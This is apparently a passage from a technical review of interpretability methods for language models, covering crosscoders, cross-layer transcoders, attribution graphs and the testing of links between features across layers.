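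The crosscoder's decoder directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, even where the norm stayed large. This is evidence against the hypothesis behind SAE Match that a persistent feature keeps the same vector, but it isn't conclusive, because a crosscoder can merge any features that are active on the same tokens. If one layer-2 feature always led to a different layer-10 feature, a single crosscoder feature could cover both, and its direction would change between layers because it represented a different meaning in each.

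A second experiment suggests one source of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read an MLP's input and reconstruct both that input and the MLP's output. The relative norms formed three clear groups: features only in the input, features only in the output, and features shared by both. The shared features tended to have similar directions in the input and output, but the correlation was low and varied a lot. The MLP seems to pass on many features largely unchanged but write them along a different direction. Such a feature could easily appear as a new one in a flow graph based on cosine similarity.

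With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure. It also described the whole model with far fewer active features. Part of that advantage comes from how features are counted, since a surname feature that spans ten layers counts as ten active features in separate SAEs but as one in a crosscoder. At large training budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

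### One dictionary for every layer

A multi-layer SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on residual-stream vectors from every layer, with each layer's vector as a separate training example. Every layer shares the same encoder and decoder, but a feature can have a different activation at each layer. Researchers can therefore follow a feature through the model on a single token, which a crosscoder doesn't allow. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* introduced the method in September 2024 and applied it mainly to Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

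The researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active in later ones. To test this, they treated a feature's activations on a token as a distribution over layers. If $h_j(x_{t,l})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $l$, then

$$P(L=l\mid t,j)=\frac{h_j(x_{t,l})}{\sum_{l'}h_j(x_{t,l'})}.$$

The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another. The variance is 0 on each token, but 9 when the two are combined. If the feature were equally active at all seven layers from 2 to 8 on both tokens, the variance would be 4 both on each token and when the two are combined.

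The same feature tends to appear at different layers on different tokens, instead of persisting through many layers on one token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single feature was active was, on average, between 54% and 88% of the variance for all features together, so most features were active at a wide range of layers. On a single token, the variance was only about 1% to 10% of the feature's own total.

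A low percentage doesn't always mean that a feature is active at only one layer on a given token. In a 24-layer model, the variance of the layer at which a feature is active could be 40 over all tokens and 2, or 5% of that, on a single token. A feature equally active at five neighbouring layers would have a variance of 2. However, heatmaps for an example prompt show that many features were active at only one layer.

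The direction drift that Lindsey and colleagues found is one possible explanation. If a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, a dictionary with fixed vectors may need a separate feature for each direction. The multi-layer SAEs also used TopK with 32 active features, which could have cut off some features at later layers.

The researchers tested the first explanation with a tuned lens, which applies a trained linear map to each layer to make its vectors more like those of the last layer. With the lens, features spread over more layers on a single token, relative to their overall spread, but the general pattern was the same. The maps were trained to predict the model's output, not to align features, so the test doesn't rule out drift.

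### From crosscoders to cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder that reads every layer at once can't show which layer computed a feature from which earlier features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also tried versions in which a feature reads at one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined this restriction with the transcoder. In the resulting cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the features at layer $\ell$ have activations $a^{(\ell)}$, and features from all layers up to $\ell$ help to predict the MLP output $y^{(\ell)}$:

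$$a^{(\ell)}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{(\ell)}_{enc}x^{(\ell)}\big),\qquad \hat y^{(\ell)}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W^{(\ell'\to \ell)}_{dec}a^{(\ell')}.$$

In a model with 18 MLPs, a feature at the third one has 16 decoder vectors, one for each MLP output from the third to the last. Training minimises the total squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,\lVert d^{(\ell)}_i\rVert\,a^{(\ell)}_i\big),$$

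where $d^{(\ell)}_i$ here joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ into one. The tanh function levels off at 1, so beyond a certain point a feature costs about the same however strongly it activates. The penalty therefore mainly limits the number of active features.

One reason to let a feature write to many layers is amplification. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so the normalisation before each block shrinks what earlier layers wrote. The model has to write the same information repeatedly to keep it readable. Single-layer transcoders need a new feature for each repetition, whereas a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can represent them all with one feature.

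Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### The replacement model and its graph

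Replacing all the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions produces a replacement model that computes with features instead of neurons. For the research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy predictions don't inflate the figure. The mismatches arose partly because errors at one layer affect the inputs to the next.

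To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction back into the replacement model at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models would respond to a change in the same way.

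An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the possible output tokens and the errors. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\big(d_s^{(\ell)}\big)^{\top}J_{\ell\to \ell_t}\,e_t .$$

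Here $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the vector the source feature writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target feature's encoder vector, and $J$ sums all paths from source to target through the residual stream and the attention heads. Each path is linear because attention and normalisation are held fixed.

Suppose the source feature is at layer 2 and the target feature is at layer 5 on the same token, with no contribution from attention. The source's decoder vectors for layers 2, 3 and 4 have dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 with the target's encoder vector. These sum to 0.6, so if the source's activation is 5, the edge weight is 3. This is the attribution formula for a single-layer transcoder with several decoder vectors instead of one, and both versions measure direct contribution.

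### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of all lengths is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

Suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature C and 40% from an error node, and C gets half its input from a token embedding and half from another error node. The embedding's influence on the output is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. No node can pass back more influence than it has, so a feature that contributes a lot to an unimportant feature still scores low.

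By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This usually removes about nine in ten nodes and all but about one in 500 edges. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, different cut-offs gave these graphs:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
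| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and embeddings rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that traces back to the token embeddings. In the example with feature C, the replacement score is 0.3. Completeness lies between 0.5 and 0.6, since non-error nodes supply half of C's input and 60% of the output's.

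The research model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". For this prompt, the graph from the 10-million-feature CLT had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for single-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. CLTs also did better on average over the test prompts.

The CLT's higher replacement score partly reflects its shorter paths. In an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. If every node got 80% of its input from non-error nodes, a two-step path would keep 64% of the influence and a four-step path only 41%. Leaving out steps the model takes would therefore raise a CLT's replacement score.

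In some graphs, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. When a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the refusal features.

### An acronym, from prompt to intervention

Ameisen and colleagues gave the research model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". They computed the graph for that token, pruned it, and grouped similar features by hand into "supernodes". For example, three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here and all three lead to the same later features.

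In the simplified graph, the features for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. Those letter features activate a "say DAG" feature and raise the score of the output "DAG". Features that respond to being inside an acronym also contribute. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that it matters mostly by changing where the model attends, an effect the graph leaves out.

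They tested the graph by changing one supernode at a time in the original model. They reversed the sign of its features' activations, computed the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, and held those outputs fixed. Then they ran the later layers normally, except that they kept the original attention patterns. Holding the outputs fixed avoids counting a feature's effect twice. If a layer-2 output helps cause a layer-3 output, adding the feature's decoder vectors at both layers while the model runs would apply part of the change twice.

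Suppressing each word weakened the features for its own letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened a "say DA_" supernode, as the graph predicts. Suppressing the single feature that promotes A in the second position had little effect on the output at the standard strength, but did have an effect at five times that strength. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the small effect at standard strength partly to the supernode's size, since it contains only one feature and the supernode for D contains six.

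These results support the general structure of the graph more than the size of its edges. With attention fixed, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it uses the same decoder and encoder vectors that define the edge. Effects further along a path are a better test of the graph. The researchers also reported the range of layers that reduced the output most for each supernode, and they reversed activations, which is a larger change than removing the feature.

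### How well the graphs predict interventions

In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in each graph and compared the effect on later features with the graph's influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means identical orderings. Few pairs had a high influence score but no ablation effect, or the reverse. Some of the agreement comes from direct edges, which the test is almost bound to confirm.

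When the same changes were made to the original model and the local replacement model, their responses one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 but a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew over the following layers. The sizes of the responses diverged more than their directions, especially with larger dictionaries. One likely reason is that the replacement model's normalisation factors stay fixed after a change.

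Long paths in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones. Single-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was smaller after one layer but grew slightly faster after several.

### Can a cross-layer transcoder skip steps?

Because a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature can write to every later layer, it can predict the result of a computation without representing the steps in between. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2024 that this approach was likely to give a causal account that differs from the model's actual mechanism.

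Suppose a model computes a Copenhagen feature at layer 1 and uses it to compute a Denmark feature at layer 5. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could represent this with two features, or with one layer-1 feature that writes the Copenhagen direction at layer 1 and the Denmark direction at layer 5. Both versions would reconstruct the MLP outputs equally well. But two strongly active features add about $2\lambda$ to the sparsity penalty and one adds about $\lambda$, so training favours the one-feature version, which leaves out the model's step from Copenhagen to Denmark.

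An intervention could distinguish the two versions. If someone removed the Copenhagen direction from the residual stream at layer 3, the model would no longer compute Denmark at layer 5, but the skipping feature would still predict the Denmark output because it would already be active at layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar case on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With single-layer transcoders, the graph had a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features kept reinforcing each other. The CLT reduced the Copenhagen path to features at layer 1, and its graph didn't show the city and country features reinforcing each other. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model does work the way the single-layer graph shows, the CLT is unfaithful to its mechanism. The comparison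 doesn't establish whether it does, because the single-layer transcoders are also approximations.

A CLT can't skip every kind of step, though. Ameisen and colleagues give an argument about addition. Suppose a feature reads two numbers, and each adds its own amount to the pre-activation $h$. Then

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect a sum in one step, so the graph needs intermediate features.

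For the prompt "36+59=", one feature in Haiku responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and it helps activate features for sums ending in 5. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if a separate path estimates the size of the sum.

### Large weights between features that never meet

An attribution graph covers one prompt. For links that hold in general, one can use a CLT's virtual weights, which add up everything the source writes before the target reads:

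$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}d^{(\ell)}_s\Big)\cdot e_t .$$

Many of the largest virtual weights are not interpretable. Millions of features share one residual stream, so the vectors of unrelated features inevitably overlap. Two features that are never active on the same token can have a large virtual weight between them that has no effect on the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For example, a research-model feature that promotes the names of games had many strong connections to features with no clear relation to games.

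They checked how common this was by taking 1,000 features related to addition and counting how often pairs of them were active together over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share linked features that were never active together in this sample. Some of those pairs may be active together in other text, so the count suggests interference but doesn't prove it.

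The usual correction is to multiply a virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) averages the source's direct contribution over all tokens, counting only those where the target is active. A second version, TWERA, gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st}=\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st},\qquad \mathrm{TWERA}_{st}=\frac{\mathbb E[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

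Suppose a target feature is active on two of ten tokens, with an activation of 1 on the first and 3 on the second. Four source features could then score as follows.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation on first token | Activation on second token | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| R | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

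ERA ranks Q above P, while TWERA ranks P first because P is active when the target is strongest. Both give R a score of zero despite its large weight, as intended. But they also give S a score of zero, even though S may matter a great deal. If S prevents the target from activating, the two will never be active together, so the correction removes a real link.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the top connections were interpretable, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But some connections with tiny virtual weights also rose to the top. TWERA therefore does much more to the ranking than remove interference. It also makes the links depend on co-activation, so it has the same problem that features may appear linked only because they share a cause.

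Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. Most links between these features were interpretable from the raw virtual weights alone.

### Training the links to be sparse

Crosscoders and CLTs penalize active features but not the number of links between them. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) add a penalty on links in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They train two TopK SAEs together, one on an MLP's input and one on its output, so that each output feature depends on only a few input features.

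The penalty uses the Jacobian, which is the table of slopes showing how much each output feature would change if each input feature changed slightly. If $x$ is the MLP's input, $y$ its output and $J_{ij}$ the slope from input feature $j$ to output feature $i$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| .$$

With 32,000 features in each dictionary, the full Jacobian would have about a billion entries per token. But only $k$ features are active on each side, so at most $k^2$ entries can be nonzero, or 1,024 for $k=32$. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for these entries that needs only three matrix multiplications. In one test, training the pair took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for a single ordinary SAE.

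In Pythia-410M, the method greatly reduced the number of large slopes while making the reconstructions only slightly worse. Automatic interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Too strong a penalty made the reconstructions much worse, almost entirely on the output side.

Sparse links could be an artefact of the penalty, so Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of the model with random weights. The slopes were much sparser in the trained model, and the penalty increased their sparsity more there than in the random one. This is good evidence that the method depends partly on structure that the model learned, though it doesn't show that any particular link is correct.

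They also tested whether slopes predict larger changes. When they reduced an input feature's activation by 1 (the median activation was 2.5), the slope almost exactly predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of 10 million pairs. But most slopes are close to zero, so most of these successes may be correct predictions of almost no change. Accuracy could be lower for the few large slopes, which are the links people would study. The test also covers only features that were already active, whereas Li found that ablating a feature often changes which TopK features are active at the next layer.

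Jacobian SAEs link features only across a single MLP. A sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder would extend the idea by penalising both the activations of its features and the edges between them. With about 88 active features per token, there are fewer than 4,000 pairs to penalise on one token, but attention adds pairs that link different tokens. The penalty could also make skipping worse. In the Copenhagen example, a feature that writes directly to layer 5 removes the link between the two steps, so it would reduce this penalty too.

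### Explaining attention patterns

Holding attention patterns fixed makes the edges of an attribution graph linear, but the graph can then leave out the most important part of a computation. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show that the model found "Sally" by looking for the word that had followed "Aunt".

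The problem was worse for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of features that respond to tokens after "(B)", but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that the graph alone would not have revealed. These features seem to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that they are crucial.

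Pairs of features can fill this gap, as they did in Ge and colleagues' "WebM" circuit. For "Aunt Sally", the pair might be "Aunt" at the current token and "the previous token was Aunt" at "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and added the results to attribution graphs.

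The number of feature pairs is one difficulty, since 100 active features at each token give every head 10,000 pairs for each pair of tokens. Several heads may also perform a task together, so examining the pairs in a single head can be misleading. A high score doesn't guarantee attention either, because the model compares each token's score with those of the other tokens. A feature pair that added 2 to every score wouldn't change the attention pattern.

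### Open tools and replications

Researchers outside Anthropic can't train a CLT on Claude, but they can apply the method to models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for this that participants in its fellowship programme developed with Decode Research. The library computes an attribution graph from existing transcoders, either single-layer or cross-layer. Users can also set features to chosen values and see how the output changes, to test a graph's predictions. Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring the graphs.

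In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind used Neuronpedia to publish replications and extensions of the work. Later that year, Gemma Scope 2 added public dictionaries that span several layers of Gemma 3 models.

Training a new CLT still takes a lot of compute, because every feature needs a decoder vector for each later layer. With the same number of features, a CLT has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder weights as a set of single-layer transcoders, where $L$ is the number of layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model about 3,844 hours. They found that CLTs did at least as well as single-layer transcoders for the same training compute, since CLTs need fewer features. They also say that single-layer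 transcoders or even plain neurons can produce useful graphs.

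## Where weight, activation and causal evidence disagree

Two features can have the same decoder vector but never be active on the same token, and one feature can activate another even though their decoder vectors are unrelated. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (November 2026), Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues prove how much the evidence from decoder vectors, activations and causal effects can disagree. They compare features from two SAEs trained at the same place in a model, so their results apply to links between layers only by analogy.

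### How the three similarities are related

Take feature $j$ from one SAE and feature $k$ from the other, with decoder vectors of length 1 and activations $f_j$ and $f_k$. Decoder similarity and activation similarity are

$$s_{dec}=d_j\cdot d_k,\qquad \rho_{act}=\frac{\mathbb E[f_jf_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[f_j^2]\,\mathbb E[f_k^2]}} .$$

Activation similarity is 0 if two features are never active together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. It is like a correlation computed without subtracting the means, which makes little difference for rarely active features.

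Causal similarity compares how removing each of two features changes the model's output. If $F$ is the rest of the model, removing feature $j$ from the activation vector $x$ changes the output by $F(x-f_jd_j)-F(x)$. The causal similarity is the cosine between the two features' output changes, taken over all inputs.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose $x$ always lies along one direction but varies in strength. One feature could activate for strengths up to 2 and another for all higher strengths, both with the same decoder vector. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose $x$ always contains equal amounts of two perpendicular directions, with one feature for each. Their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

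Causal similarity depends on both. If the output responds linearly to changes in $x$, with the same table of slopes $J$ (the Jacobian) for every input, then

$$s_{caus}=\rho_{act}\times\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

Causal similarity is the product of activation similarity and transformed cosine, so an activation similarity of 0.8 and a transformed cosine of 0.9 give a causal similarity of 0.72. Two features that are never active together have a causal similarity of 0, whatever their directions.

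The cosine in this formula compares the decoder vectors after the rest of the model has transformed them, so it can differ greatly from the original cosine. Perpendicular vectors can have identical effects. Nearly parallel vectors can also have opposite effects. For example, suppose two decoder vectors point along $u+0.1v$ and $u-0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but if only the $v$ component affects the later layers, removing one feature pushes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other.

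The formula is exact only if the output responds linearly to the feature. Suvorikova and colleagues bound the error, but their bound requires a limit on the curvature of the response all the way from the feature's full activation to zero. No such limit exists if the output is a later JumpReLU or TopK feature, because that later feature's activation can jump.

Two features have high causal similarity when removing either one has a similar effect on the output. This can be true even if neither feature influences the other, so testing for a link between layers requires changing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one changes.

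### Three examples in two dimensions

Examples of the same disagreements between layers are easy to construct. In these examples, the residual stream has two dimensions, feature A is at the earlier layer, and feature B is at the later one.

A feature can affect a later feature even when their directions differ. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 0) and feature A reads and writes the first number, so its activation is 3. The MLP between A and B reads the first number and writes twice its value into the second, which makes the stream (3, 6). Feature B reads and writes the second number, so its activation is 6. Removing A sets the first number to 0, so the MLP writes 0 and B's activation falls to 0.

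Two features in different layers can have the same decoder vector even when removing the earlier one has no effect on the later one. Suppose a model's activation vector has two numbers. The first records how strongly a token looks like a surname, and the second is 4 in English text and −4 in French. Feature A reads this vector at one layer, feature B reads it at a later layer, and the layer in between leaves it unchanged. Both features have the decoder vector (1, 0) and a bias of −4, but A has the encoder vector (1, 1) and B has (1, −1). On an English surname, (3, 4), A has an activation of 3 and B is off. On a French surname, (3, −4), A is off and B has an activation of 3. Removing A doesn't change B in either case, because B stays off on the English surname and A was already off on the French one.

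Two features can have matching activations because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. Suppose the residual stream consists of two numbers, and an early layer always writes the same amount into both, so the stream might be (3, 3) or (5, 5). Feature A reads and writes the first number, and feature B, in a later layer, reads and writes the second. The layer between them changes nothing. A and B always have equal activations, but removing A from (3, 3) leaves (0, 3), so B stays at 3.

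| Example | Decoder cosine | Virtual weight | Activation similarity | Change in B when A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different directions, real effect | 0 | 0 | 1 | −6 |
| Same direction, no effect | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared cause | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows differ only in the last column, so no combination of decoder cosine, virtual weight and joint activation can distinguish a real effect through an MLP from a shared cause. Ablation can distinguish them, as can a transcoder for the MLP, which would have a feature that reads the first number and writes the second. In the middle row, both kinds of weight evidence indicate a link that never operates, and the mistake is visible only in the activations.

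A trained SAE feature can have a high cosine similarity to a target feature but no effect on it when ablated. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched SAE features to 22 target features and counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as a successful recovery. In a deliberately degraded SAE, one match had a similarity of 0.92 but was never active for its target, so ablating it did nothing. Even in a good SAE, 2 of the 22 matches failed this way, both with similarities above 0.9999. Across both SAEs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.657 with the logarithm of ablation specificity, which measures how much more an ablation changes the target than everything else.

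### Do matched features have the same effect?

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how often features with similar vectors have similar effects. The experiment used image models rather than language models, and it paired features from SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds. It therefore tests whether two features are the same, not whether one produces the other.

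Li paired features one to one by decoder cosine, ablated each member of a pair separately, and compared how each ablation changed the image model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. For example, a partner whose ablation has the same effect at half the strength just passes. Each row of the table covers 2,560 pairs.

| Image model and layer | Pairs that passed | Pairs with decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7 |
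|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAEs | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 |

In these three settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, but 11% to 41% of the pairs above that level failed. When Li shuffled the partners among trained features, none of the 4,608 pairs passed.

The reason for many of the failures is visible at the layer itself. If $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the activation similarity and $r$ the overall strength of the partner's activations relative to the first feature's, the relative squared difference between what the two features add to the reconstruction is exactly

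$$1+r^2-2r\,c\,\rho .$$

With $r=1$, $c=0.98$ and $\rho=0.95$, this is 0.14. With $\rho=0.7$ it is 0.63, although the decoder vectors are as close as before.

An activation-based rule that predicted a pass when this number was at most 0.25 was wrong for 23 to 34 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines alone was wrong for 57 to 86. Li added the activation-based rule after seeing the main results, but it also did better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features.

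One exception persisted in a further test on independent images. The two features made nearly the same contribution at the layer, differing by 0.178, but their effects on the output differed by 0.451. The later layers had amplified the small mismatch, as the Jacobian formula allows.

### Testing links between layers with triples

Droste and colleagues tested decoder cosine on links between layers. They looked for triples of a state feature $s$ in the residual stream before a layer, an update feature $u$ in that layer's MLP output, and a target feature $t$ in the residual stream after the layer. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, each with 33,024 features, for the residual stream after layer 7, the MLP output of layer 8, and the residual stream after layer 8.

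These dictionaries allow about 36 trillion triples, so Droste and colleagues narrowed them down in stages:

1. They ran the model on 20 million tokens and stored the 64 strongest features per token at each site.
2. They encoded the stream after the layer with and without the MLP output, to measure how much the MLP changed each target.
3. On each token, they kept the triples with the largest product of three numbers: the state feature's activation, the update feature's activation and the change in the target. This left about 199 million candidates.
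4. They discarded triples with too few joint activations, pruned the rest to 262,735, and ranked them by an interaction score.

The interaction score measures whether the target is more active than $s$ and $u$ would predict separately:

$$I=\frac{\mathbb E[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb E[t\mid s]-\mathbb E[t\mid u]+\mathbb E[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)} .$$

Here $\mathbb E[t\mid s,u]$ is the target's average activation on tokens where $s$ and $u$ are both active. Suppose the average is 0.2 over all tokens, 1 when $s$ is active, 2 when $u$ is active and 5 when both are. If the two contributions added up, the last average would be 1 + 2 − 0.2 = 2.8. The actual average is 2.2 higher, and dividing by a standard deviation of 1.1 gives a score of 2.

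To test a triple, they took tokens on which $s$ and $u$ were both active, removed $u$'s contribution from the MLP output, and encoded the altered stream. If $\tilde t$ is the target's new activation, the effect is

$$A=\frac{\mathbb E[t\mid s,u]-\mathbb E[\tilde t\mid s,u]}{\mathrm{std}(t)} .$$

An effect counts as strong if its absolute value is at least 2, so a triple can count whether removing $u$ lowers or raises the target. In the example, if removing $u$ lowered the target's average from 5 to 2, the effect would be 2.7.

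A smaller version of the experiment, run on Gemma 3 4B with SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma 3 4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples after filtering | 262,735 | 231,198 |
| Tested by ablation | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 (14.5%) | 12,139 (40.5%) |
| Strong, with both cosines below 0.7 | 33,550 (88.0%) | 6,506 (53.6%) |
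| Strong, with both cosines below 0.4 | 23,677 (62.1%) | 2,291 (18.9%) |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder vector with those of the state and update features. In Pythia, a cut-off of 0.7 on either one would miss 88.0% of the strong triples. Even a cut-off of 0.4 would miss most of them.

### What the missed triples mean

Droste and colleagues interpret the missed triples as interactions, in which an update creates the target only when the right state is already present. This could happen if, for example, the target's threshold is 5 and the state and update features contribute 3 each. Neither feature alone would activate the target, so removing the update would switch the target off.

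The main test removes only the update feature and uses the state feature just to choose the tokens, so it doesn't show that the target needs both. Showing that would also require removing the state feature and measuring the target.

A smaller experiment tested the link from state to update by ablating the state feature in the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of state and update features, using 500,000 tokens. In 91.9% of these pairs, the update feature changed by at least two standard deviations, with a median of 40.6. This is good evidence that MLP features depend on features already in the residual stream, a dependence that decoder cosine isn't designed to detect. The share is probably lower for typical pairs, since only the highest-ranked ones were tested.

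Decoder cosine may miss many of these triples for a simpler reason than an interaction. It ignores the update feature's activation, and it uses the target's decoder vector, although the target's pre-activation is computed with its encoder vector. As in the deactivation experiment on flow graphs, removing an MLP feature lowers the target's pre-activation by exactly that feature's direct contribution. An update feature with an activation of 20 and a virtual weight of 0.3 contributes 6, which can be a strong effect. Droste and colleagues don't compare their triples with virtual weights, so their result is evidence against decoder cosine but not against all evidence from weights.

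The TopK SAEs could also increase the number of strong effects in Pythia, because ablating one feature often changes which others are in the top $K$. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU, where features don't compete this way, which might be one reason cosine misses fewer triples in Gemma.

Two standard deviations may also be a small change for a rare feature. If a target feature activates at 10 on one token in a thousand and is otherwise off, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.32. A change of 0.64, or 6% of its activation when it is on, would then count as strong. The formula doesn't restrict which tokens are used to compute the standard deviation, and a median effect of 40.6 is hard to explain if only tokens where the feature is active are used.

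The percentages are calculated over triples, not distinct links. An update feature that drives a target in the presence of 50 different state features can produce 50 strong triples, so a few such features could strongly influence the 88.0% figure.

### Precision and recall

Although decoder cosine misses most strong triples, a high cosine is still good evidence of an effect. Precision is the share of proposed links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that a method finds. Treating a strong ablation effect as a real link gives these figures for the cosine between update and target in Pythia:

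| Cut-off | Triples at or above it | Strong effects | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |

Only 14.5% of all tested triples are strong, and strong effects are almost five times as common among triples with a cosine of at least 0.7. This agrees with the deactivation results of Laptev and colleagues, where the closest match worked better than a random choice from the top five. Counting triples in which either cosine reaches 0.7 raises recall to 12.0%. In the additional triples, the target resembles a feature already in the stream, so the MLP may be strengthening or weakening that feature.

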